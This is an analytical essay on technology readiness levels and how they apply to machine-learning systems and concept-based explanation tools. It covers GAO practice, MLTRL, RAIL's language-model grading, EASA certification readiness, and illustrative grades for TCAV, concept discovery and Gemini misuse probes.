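The project manager first writes a plan covering the purpose of the assessment, the definitions to use, how much evidence a grade requires and what will happen if reviewers disagree. The manager then recruits a team, usually three to five experts from outside the project, who check the plan before they start. If a field has too few independent experts, a separate board can review the team's work.

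The next step is to identify the critical technologies. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements on time and within budget, and if it is new or the project uses it in a new way. To avoid an arbitrary list, the project breaks the system into parts and asks two sets of questions about each. The technical questions include whether the part has been modified or will be used in a different environment. The programmatic questions include whether the part directly affects what the system must do and whether a poor understanding of it could raise costs. A part is a candidate if at least one answer in each set is yes. In the mole example, the network would probably qualify and the computer monitor would not.

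Familiar technologies are easy to overlook. When GAO examined the Crusader, an artillery system that the US Army began developing in 1994, it found that the Army had overestimated the maturity of critical technologies. The Army had also missed some critical technologies, partly because it had long experience with some of them.

For each critical technology, the team defines a relevant environment based on the conditions most likely to cause failure, and agrees with the manager on what evidence would demonstrate each level. The team then reviews test data and analytical reports, interviews the people who ran the tests, and checks that the tested version and the test conditions were acceptable. After this review, it assigns a level to each technology. If the mole classifier's developers had used photographs from a different kind of camera, the team might accept their results as evidence for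 level 4 but not for level 5.

Managers check the team's report for factual errors and add a written response. The report also includes dissenting views. If a technology is not mature enough, the project can switch to a more mature alternative, relax its requirements or write a technology maturation plan, which lists the further tests and engineering work needed to reach the target level. GAO recommends reaching at least level 6, and preferably level 7, before product development begins.

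Teams can run a lighter version of the assessment on their own work between major decisions. GAO considers this useful for tracking progress but recommends the full procedure before a large commitment of money. The experts GAO consulted said a grade stays current for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

### Why machine learning strains the scale

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, so its accuracy can fall when its inputs change, even if nobody has touched the code. A valve that has passed its tests, by contrast, will normally behave the same way until it wears out or is redesigned. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that finds meteors in videos of the night sky. At stations in Australia and New Zealand, fireflies and other insects caused false detections.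 Smoke and shifting cloud patterns can also change the video at a station where the network already works.

Such failures can stay hidden. Lavin and colleagues describe a recycling app in which a first model identifies an item and the user then adds information. A slight decline in that model's accuracy may make little difference until someone photographs an unusual item and the whole app fails. Users can also change the mix of inputs. If pathologists submit only the slides they find hardest, the mix will differ from the one the model was trained on.

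Hardware can lose a grade too. On one US weather satellite programme, further tests showed that a technology was less mature than its developers had thought, so its original grade had been mistaken. A machine-learning system can lose a grade that was correct when reviewers assigned it, because the world has changed since then.

### Levels for machine learning

Lavin and colleagues adapted the scale in a framework called Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL). It adds a level 0 for theory and specifies the data and the review for each level:

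| Level | Main work | Data | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: First principles | Ideas and mathematics | None required | Head of the research team |
| 1: Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on particular properties | A sample, real or synthetic | Research team |
| 2: Proof of principle | Tests in simulated conditions | Public benchmarks or simulations | Checks that the results support the research claims |
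| 3: System development | Cleaner code with automated tests | Mostly as at level 2 | Engineers join the panel |
| 4: Proof of concept | Demonstration in a real scenario | Real, representative data | Usefulness, data quality, security and privacy |
| 5: Capability | Handover from research to product development | Mostly as at level 4 | Research requirements met, product requirements drafted |
| 6: Application development | Product-quality code | Several sources, including deliberately difficult inputs | Code, ethics and legal compliance |
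| 7: Integration | Connection to existing systems | A fixed reference set for comparing versions | Data pipelines and tests |
| 8: Flight-ready | Tests of the final form | Live inputs, with automatic logging | Every requirement, with all interested groups represented |
| 9: Deployment | Monitoring and maintenance | Continuous checks for changes in the data | Repeated at regular intervals |

One useful test at level 8 is shadow mode, in which the model processes live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs.

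At level 6, if the intended use calls for explanations, the framework requires the team to test whether they faithfully interpret the model's decisions in the context of the users' own tasks. For a concept-based explanation, this covers both whether the network uses the concept and whether the explanation helps users. But Lavin and colleagues do not specify a faithfulness measure or a passing score, and existing measures can disagree, so each team would have to choose and defend its own measure and score.

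Each level ends with a gated review, in which reviewers go through an ethics checklist and either pass the technology or list the remaining work. Researchers make up the early panels, and engineers, product managers and eventually users' representatives join later. A technology may enter above level 0, for example at level 3 if the team starts with an existing model, but it cannot skip a level after that. Lavin and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of adjusting a pretrained model to new data and deploying it, which skips levels 5 to 7.

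Each technology has a readiness card, a short record that the team updates at every level. The published example describes a tool for examining brain tissue at level 4. According to the card, the tool is over 97% accurate on the five main types of brain cancer, but the training images and the images in use must come from exactly the same sensor. A new source of images, such as a different scanner, would require retraining the whole model. A human expert must also take part, and nobody has validated the tool for other diseases.

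The framework also includes backward moves, which Lavin and colleagues call switchbacks. A team may discover a technical gap while combining parts and return one of them from level 4 to level 2. A review panel may also send a part back, often from level 6 or 7 to level 4, sometimes because priorities or funding have changed. Any change to a deployed component must send it back to level 7 or lower. After a switchback, the part loses its grade and has to pass the reviews again, which distinguishes the process from simple retraining. The meteor project used a switchback to return a new training technique from level 8 to level 7 without delaying the rest of the system.

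A system's level is the lowest level among its parts. If the mole classifier is at level 8, its data pipeline at level 6 and its display at level 4, the system is at level 4, and further work on the classifier will not raise it. This prevents a strong part from hiding a weak one. But a system with one unfinished part can have the same level as a system with ten, so readers also need the level of each part.

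Lavin and colleagues illustrate the framework with five areas of work, from recycling to particle physics. They often describe what would probably have gone wrong without it, but they do not compare any of these projects with a similar one run differently. The examples show that teams can use the framework, but they do not show how much it improves the result. Lavin and colleagues call it a pilot's checklist rather than an autopilot, and say the full process may be excessive for simple uses.

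### The European Commission's version and clinical scales

In 2020, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues adapted the nine levels to AI for AI Watch, a European Commission initiative. Their main addition, summarised by Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) in *RAIL*, was a set of charts that plot readiness against generality. Only narrow applications reached the high levels. A mole classifier for one clinic's camera might be at level 7 while a classifier for any photograph of skin is still at level 3. Assessors therefore have to state the range of tasks that an AI readiness grade covers.

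Vasquez and colleagues also list recent work in medicine. In 2025, a group led by Mahsa Sayyari proposed a nine-level readiness scale for clinical AI, after a systematic review and a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions. Another group published a protocol for a review that uses readiness levels to map AI tools for maternal health. Publishing a scale does not show that different assessors would give the same tool the same grade, which a hospital would need to know before relying on the grade.

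### RAIL: grades from language models

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so Vasquez and colleagues built RAIL, which assigns a level from a written description. They first merged the Commission's scale, MLTRL and a model of data readiness into one nine-level scale. One language model then reads the description, finds the most realistic environment in which the work has succeeded and proposes a level *ℓ*. Six others each look for one kind of gap: an unclear goal, missing data, poor data quality, doubtful legality, missing expert knowledge or an untested algorithm. Each of the six sets a cap of 9 if it finds no gap, or of 6 or 4 if it finds one. Ordinary program code combines the answers:

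level = the smallest of *ℓ*, *c*₁, …, *c*₆ and *ρ*

Here *c*₁ to *c*₆ are the caps. *ρ* is 7 if the work belongs to a regulated field and the description does not mention certification, and 9 otherwise. An eighth language model reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it.

Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institution, using the model Qwen3 32B. They also had the same model grade the theses by itself, following three different scales:

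| Grader and scale | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One model, original scale | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| One model, Commission's AI scale | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| One model, merged scale | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| RAIL, merged scale | 4.5 | 3–5 |

The study reports no accuracy figure because no experts had graded the theses. Using the Commission's scale, the single model put six of the ten theses at level 7. Vasquez and colleagues argue that the scale led it to overrate the work, since student projects rarely get so close to operation. Their argument is plausible, but it does not show that RAIL's lower grades are correct. When both used the merged scale, RAIL agreed with the single model on eight of the ten theses but took about six times as long (131 seconds per thesis against 22).

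Vasquez and colleagues report that Juan Betancourt's team compared an earlier assistant, also using language models, with experts on eight prototypes. The assistant assigned the same readiness level as the experts on four and came within one level on three more. Eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate of accuracy, and an error of one level can matter when funding depends on reaching level 6.

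RAIL imposes a cap only when the description mentions a gap, and more test cases would not fix this weakness. One thesis, on detecting tomatoes, dropped from level 5 to level 4 because its author wrote that the real validation images were unbalanced between classes. Without that sentence, it would apparently have stayed at level 5. RAIL also does not check whether the description is true, whereas GAO's reviewers have to verify the tests. RAIL could help sort many projects for closer inspection, but a tool's developers could easily write a description that earns a high grade.

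### Certification readiness

A technology can work well and still be unusable because no rules exist for approving it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore has a separate scale, the certification readiness level, which it is developing with the research consortium CONCERTO and the Clean Aviation partnership. EASA's *Innovation Services* page summarises the nine steps:

1. The regulator becomes familiar with the technology and its planned use.
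2. Everyone involved confirms the assumptions about that use and the safety objectives.
3. They identify the regulations that need changing first.
4. They set out the main principles for technical standards and a roadmap for new rules.
5. They extend the roadmap to the rest of aviation, including air traffic management and crew licensing.
6. The necessary technical knowledge and a first draft of the rules are available.
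7. Mature drafts of the certification requirements exist, where the product needs them.
8. The product has its certificate.
9. Its design, operation and maintenance have proved themselves in service.

Most of these steps describe progress by regulators rather than progress in the technology, so WG-135, a working group at the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, describes the scale as a measure of how mature the regulatory framework is. The group is turning the scale into a standard and aims to publish a guidance document in June 2028, so the detailed criteria may still change.

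Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues explain in *HUCAN* why developers should approach the regulator before their product is mature. A team that goes from TRL 2 to TRL 6 without consulting the regulator may have to redesign the product to meet the rules. The risk is greater with machine learning, because conventional certification relies on checking systems that follow fixed rules, and a trained network may be too opaque for such checks. Lanzi and colleagues also use human readiness levels, which grade how ready a technology is for its intended users. A prototype could therefore have a high TRL even if its users were unprepared and the regulations for it had not been written.

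### Criticisms and replies

Developers have reasons to overrate the readiness of their own technology. GAO warns that contractors may be too optimistic before they win a contract, and that managers may accept immature technology because its promised performance attracts funding. Independent review is the standard safeguard, but reviewers can correct only the ratings of technologies they are asked to examine. In its 2015 assessment of the Columbia class of submarines, the US Navy did not list several technologies as critical, and GAO concluded that this understated the programme's risk. Some agencies use standard questionnaires that calculate a readiness level from the answers. These make ratings more repeatable, though some of the experts GAO consulted worry that box-ticking replaces critical judgement.

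Another objection is that one number cannot represent many different properties. Vasquez and colleagues cite interviews by Samuel Browne's team with defence experts, who considered the traditional scale ineffective for AI. The team proposed minimum standards for alignment, justified confidence, governance, human readiness and data readiness. Under these standards, a commercial system at TRL 9 could fall to level 1. Defenders of the traditional scale can reply that it was meant to measure only technical maturity, and that organisations can use other scales alongside it. GAO also stresses that an assessment is more than a number because the report gives the evidence for each technology, but this answers the objection only if decision-makers read the report.

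The scale doesn't measure value either. A tool could reach level 9 by running reliably for years even if its users would make equally good decisions without it. A level also doesn't show how hard the next one will be to reach, so some organisations add a separate five-point scale of difficulty. GAO accepts that an assessment doesn't measure a project's overall risk or its chances of meeting cost and schedule targets. It regards maturity as one important component of risk and says managers should combine it with other analyses.

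GAO's main evidence that maturity matters comes from its own case studies. GAO's *Best Practices*, a report from 1999, named immature technologies as a main source of problems in weapon programmes. The 2020 guide repeats four of its cases:

| Product | Technology levels at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
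| Hughes satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

Differences in how armies and companies run their projects could explain part of this pattern, since both products with immature technologies were weapons and both with mature technologies were commercial. GAO also notes that the Comanche's costs and delays had other causes, including changes to the programme's scope, funding and pace.

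## Applying readiness assessment to concept-based tools

Few explanation tools have published readiness grades, and none seems to be readily available for a concept-based tool. The closest examples are a grade for feature-importance software and a set of grades for industrial prototypes. Nearly all the evidence for the first grade concerns the software rather than the explanations it produces.

### A level 5 grade for a feature-importance tool

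Prometheus-X's *ALT-AI Technology Readiness Level Assessment* (2024) puts AffectLog Trustworthy AI (ALT-AI) at level 5. The software profiles datasets, produces compliance documents and explains models. One of its explanation methods shuffles the values in one column of a table and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. If shuffling "age" makes them much worse, the model depends on age. The method uses neither concepts nor activations.

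The evidence for level 5 consists mainly of these results:

- The software processed real records from two project partners, Maskott and Inokufu.
- It replaced personal identifiers with coded ones and generated documents for European data-protection and AI law.
- It handled a million rows of artificial data without running out of memory.
- Automated tests checked the code, its security and its interfaces.

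To reach level 6, the software would have to run on a partner's systems with real-time data, complete a live transaction in Prometheus-X's data-sharing network, and finish its audits within a set time on the partner's hardware.

A version that marked the wrong column as important could pass all three tests. The checks on its output files are just as undemanding. The fairness statistics file passes if its numbers are not negative and its Gini coefficients, which measure inequality, are between 0 and 1. The dataset summary passes if it is not empty and includes the source of the data.

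Prometheus-X also lists among its known limitations that the connectors for neural networks had run only on dummy models, because no partner had supplied a production model. The partners' data therefore support level 5 for profiling datasets, but not for explaining a neural network in use. Under Lavin and colleagues' weakest-part rule, a product sold as an explainer of neural networks would probably be at level 4 or below.

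The choice of scale can also change the level assigned. Prometheus-X requires an operational environment at level 6, whereas NASA requires only a relevant one. A panel using NASA's wording might accept the partners' stored records as a relevant environment and rate the same software at level 6. The assessment names no independent assessor, so readers cannot tell whether anyone outside the project reviewed it.

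### Four industrial prototypes and a French catalogue

*Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, from the European software research programme ITEA, reports level 6 or higher for four prototypes. The prototypes come from EXPLAIN, a project that ran from May 2022 to May 2025. They detect anomalies, monitor vibration in machines, inspect products from images, and support operators of froth flotation, a process that separates minerals from ore.

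Some evidence of real use supports these grades. One company has launched the vibration monitor commercially, and another uses the inspection tool internally. EXPLAIN's teams also evaluated the prototypes with interviews, surveys and real-world tests. However, ITEA publishes the grades in a two-page summary of the project's successes, without an assessment record or the names of the explanation methods. The summary mentions checking that a model has learned "relevant concepts", but this could describe many kinds of explanation. A factory may also buy a vibration monitor because its warnings are accurate, whatever the quality of its explanations.

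Confiance.ai, a French programme on AI for critical systems, is a more likely source of a grade for a concept-based tool. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) reports that the programme's founding members, who include Airbus, Renault, Thales and several research institutes, presented a methodology and a catalogue of software components in March 2024, after three years of work. IRT SystemX's *IA de confiance* (2025) lists explainability among the properties that the institute builds into its systems. A tool's inclusion in such a catalogue would not replace a grade, and neither would its developers' reputation, because a component can be worth sharing at almost any readiness level.

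### What certification experts expect from explanations

What certifiers ask for is the best guide to a fair assessment, since there is no published example. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts on explainable AI and certification in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Some thought explanations would have little influence on certification, because regulators can set performance thresholds instead and explanations of complex systems are neither robust nor complete enough. Others had used explanation methods to find real errors and wanted them included as a small part of the evidence, alongside testing and formal verification.

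Almost all the interviewees doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without user studies. Two raised the more basic problem that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume the evidence itself is correct, and have no process for checking that assumption. The assumption is usually reasonable for a crash test. But a developer could submit a TCAV score in good faith and still mislead the certifier if the CAV responded to the background of the concept images.

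Another interviewee said that testers of ordinary software group similar inputs and run one test for each group. Such groups are hard to form for a neural network. The same difficulty affects explanations, since a CAV that works on one image collection may fail on another that people would see as similar.

Fresz and colleagues expect that more interviews would not change the overall picture. This seems too confident, because they recruited the participants from their own networks in three neighbouring countries. They also describe a car-safety standard, ISO 21448, that recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data or on artefacts, and say that this analysis can serve as a pass-or-fail criterion. Concept audits are meant to check the same thing, so some industries may start using concept-based evidence sooner than the more sceptical interviewees expected.

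### From a general aim to a method

*AI Assessment in Practice* describes a Swiss certification scheme that tries to connect general aims with specific tests. Forster, Schilling and colleagues built it with the certification company CertX from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. They reviewed 95 technical methods and selected 50 for testing, considering their relevance, running time, computing requirements and need for information. The paper names no concept-based method. It is also unclear how many of the 95 deal with explanations, because the paper first describes them as covering everything from explainability to security and later counts them all under reliability.

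The scheme has 29 objectives for transparency, with 53 ways of showing compliance. Applicants have to justify their choice of explanation method and evaluate it both statistically and with human reviewers. In one example, an applicant with a linear model reports the inputs with the largest weights, which are easy to accept as evidence because they are part of the model itself. The examples give no equally direct rule for a neural network, where the explanation is a separate calculation that could be wrong. Forster and colleagues did try the scheme on the kinds of network that concept methods explain, using a skin-lesion classifier and a detector of vehicles on construction sites.

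### Aviation guidance on explanations

EASA published more detailed guidance in March 2024, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. Under this guidance, explanations for engineers, regulators and accident investigators should help strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias and show the absence of unintended behaviour. Explanations for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users should be clear, relevant to the task, detailed enough for the user and available at the right time.

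The guidance gives long notes on most of these qualities. On timing, for example, it explains that a pilot in an urgent situation may gain nothing from an explanation until afterwards. A further objective is for the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. Validity matters most for faithfulness, but the guidance has no notes on how to comply with this objective. The guidance suggests some methods for image networks, including saliency maps and pictures that strongly activate a filter. It does not list TCAV, but it calls the list illustrative, so TCAV is not ruled out.

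EASA also covers the reuse of approved models. Nine objectives deal with engineers' explanations, confidence estimates, monitoring and data recording. All nine apply again if the model gets a new application, and seven, including the choice of explanation methods, apply again if it only moves to a new installation. A readiness grade for an explanation tool should likewise not carry over automatically when the tool is reused.

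These rules are still developing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (EASA, 2026).

EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

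Suppose an engineer uses TCAV to look for shortcuts and checks each one it flags by editing images. The edits will expose false alarms, but they won't reveal shortcuts that TCAV missed, so the engineer still relies on TCAV alone for negative results. Concluding that a model has no shortcuts therefore requires much stronger evidence that the tool is reliable than using it to produce a list of suspected shortcuts to test.

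### A railway method for checkable requirements

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, offer a way to specify that evidence. They start with a general concern about AI, break it into narrower goals and turn each goal into a requirement that is either true or false. They then assign each requirement a measurement and a remedy to apply if the system fails.

Their example is a network that marks the track in images from a driverless regional train. For the concern "lack of robustness", they list conditions such as sensor noise, poor lighting, bad weather and dust on the lens. The requirement is:

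performance under condition *i* ≥ threshold *i*, for every condition *i*

Performance here is the overlap between the predicted track and the labelled one. Experts in safety, AI and railways set the thresholds, taking into account how likely and how serious each condition is. Where measurement can't replace judgement, as in the choice of model design, the requirement can be approval by a fixed number of independent experts.

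Another of their requirements is that artificial training images be realistic enough. To check this, the team would pass real and artificial images through the network and compare the two sets of activations. The artificial images fail if the distance between the two distributions exceeds a threshold.

Schnitzer and colleagues name "lack of explainability" as a concern but do not work it through. Their method could be extended to a concept audit. Suppose the network might recognise ballast, the bed of stones under most tracks, instead of the rails. It would then fail where rails run through a paved street. A possible set of requirements, with thresholds chosen only for illustration, is:

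| Goal | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The concept vector represents ballast | On a second railway line, it separates images with and without ballast with an AUC of at least 0.90 |
| The audit finds the fault | It flags at least 95% of networks with a planted reliance on ballast |
| The audit seldom raises a false alarm | It flags at most 10% of networks without that reliance |
| The list of concepts is adequate | Two independent railway experts have approved it |

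The second and third requirements need more test networks than a research paper usually includes. If an audit finds 18 of 20 planted faults, its true detection rate could still be as low as 68%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. To support a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, it would have to find 59 out of 59, because an audit with a 95% detection rate would find them all just under 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). For a rate of at least 80%, 14 out of 14 would be enough. Showing that false alarms occur at most 10% of the time would take 29 sound networks with no alarms. These figures assume that planted faults resemble natural ones, which experts would have to judge separately.

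### Three illustrative assessments

The grades below are the author's own illustrations, based on NASA's definitions and published evidence. No independent panel has reviewed them. Each tool is taken to include the concept data, the calculation and the person who acts on the result. Each range runs from the grade a strict panel might give to the highest grade the evidence could reasonably support.

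#### TCAV for auditing a skin-lesion classifier

Before releasing a classifier to hospitals, a developer wants to know whether it treats rulers or dark corners as signs of melanoma. The critical function is to detect such a shortcut without raising too many false alarms. A relevant environment would consist of the actual classifier and photographs from the hospitals' cameras and patients. The operational environment is the developer's normal release process, in which ordinary staff run the audit against a deadline.

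TCAV agreed with the ground truth on Kim and colleagues' captioned images, and its scores changed little across three skin-lesion datasets when the concept activation vectors were held fixed. These results justify readiness level 3, and a lenient panel could accept level 4 for concepts that are easy to isolate.

The results closest to the intended use are less encouraging. Results for the "ruler" concept conflicted between layers of the melanoma classifier in *Explaining Explainability*, and TCAV missed the response to medical instruments in Storås and colleagues' endoscopy network. A readiness level of 3 to 4 is defensible. Level 5 would require a known detection rate on classifiers with planted shortcuts, using the hospitals' images, and evidence that two teams collecting their own concept images reach the same conclusion.

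If the developer used TCAV only to suggest leads, the range would not rise, but the missing evidence would matter less. The developer would need to know how often the leads were useful, but could accept an audit that misses some faults if other tests look for them.

#### Automatic discovery for an endoscopy network

Here the developer has no list of suspect concepts to check. The tool extracts recurring concepts from a network that separates normal from abnormal images of the gut, and gastroenterologists then name the concepts and decide which look wrong. A relevant environment would include images from endoscopes at several hospitals and doctors with the usual amount of time for such a review.

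On everyday photographs, discovery methods have found associations that few people would have thought to test, such as basketball with players' jerseys. The medical evidence is more limited. In Storås and colleagues' study, the second explanation method found the link between instruments and normal images that TCAV missed. This is a promising proof of concept, but it comes from one network and one public dataset, and it provides little evidence about ACE or CRAFT, which find concepts differently.

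Hardly any evidence supports the doctors' part of the tool. Nobody knows how often gastroenterologists would give the same concept the same name, or whether they would find more faults with a list of concepts than with a sorted set of the network's mistakes. The planted-fault trial suggested for engineers would also work with doctors.

A readiness level of 2 or 3 is defensible for automatic concept discovery in endoscopy. A strict panel would choose level 2 because the endoscopy study was not designed to measure how well automatic discovery performs. The same algorithms might be rated higher on photographs of vans and basketball players, but those ratings would not apply to endoscopy, because most people can recognise a jersey, while an unfamiliar pattern in the gut may be an artefact, a disease or normal tissue.

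#### Activation probes as misuse detectors in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues' probes detect attempts to use Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks. Their environment is live traffic, which includes long conversations, harmless security questions and attackers who try to avoid detection.

The best probes did well on data that differed from their training data, and Google has put probes informed by this work into user-facing versions of Gemini. Some version of the technology has therefore run in its operational environment, which supports level 7 or 8. Level 9 would require a record of successful operation, with error rates on live traffic, results against attackers who adapt, and a procedure for detecting changes in the traffic. Google may have such records, and a panel that could see them might raise the grade, or lower it if the probes missed too much.

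The grade covers the tested designs, many of which are not strictly concept vectors. An ordinary linear probe that averages its scores would deserve a lower grade for this use because it does poorly on long prompts. A new version of Gemini would also have different activations, so the developers would have to retrain and retest the probes before the grade could apply.

The same probes would have a much lower readiness level if used to explain Gemini's answers, because accurate detection does not show that the model uses what a probe detects. The published evidence supports level 2 or 3 for that use.

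### Grading only the software

All these grades would change if assessors asked only whether the software runs reliably and performs the specified calculation. A software library's operational environment is an engineer's computer, and many concept methods already run there. *Xplique* (2024), from the French and Canadian dependable-AI research project DEEL, describes a toolbox that includes CAVs and CRAFT. The library by Poché and colleagues offers automatic concept discovery for language models.

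| Tool and use | Whole tool in its stated use | Software alone |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, auditing a skin-lesion classifier | 3–4 | 7–8 |
| Automatic discovery, reviewing an endoscopy network | 2–3 | 6–7 |
| Probes, detecting misuse of Gemini | 7–8 | 8–9 |
| The same probes, explaining Gemini's answers | 2–3 | 8–9 |

The figures in the last column are also the author's own. Discovery gets a slightly lower software grade than TCAV because its implementations are newer and involve more steps that can fail. The probes get the highest grade because similar software already runs in a commercial service.

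Even a software grade can fall without any change to the tool. Xplique's *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2* warned that some methods might not work as expected with version 3 of Keras, a library the toolbox depends on, and recommended an older version of TensorFlow. A user who installed the newer version could not rely on a grade based on the older one.

NASA's readiness level 3 requires proof of a tool's critical function, so the assessment depends on what that function is. If the stated function were to calculate TCAV scores, the argument that readiness levels measure only technical maturity would justify the software grades. But a hospital needs more from an audit tool than a score. If the stated function is to detect reliance on rulers, a tool that misses the rulers fails at level 3, even if its software runs well and calculates the score perfectly.

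The ALT-AI assessment shows how easily the two kinds of grade can be confused. Its level 5 fairly describes software that has processed real data from partners, but a buyer who sees only "Trustworthy AI, level 5" could take it as a grade for the explanations. Assessors could prevent this by publishing one grade for the software and another for the explanation in its stated use, and by naming the network, data and decision that the second grade covers.
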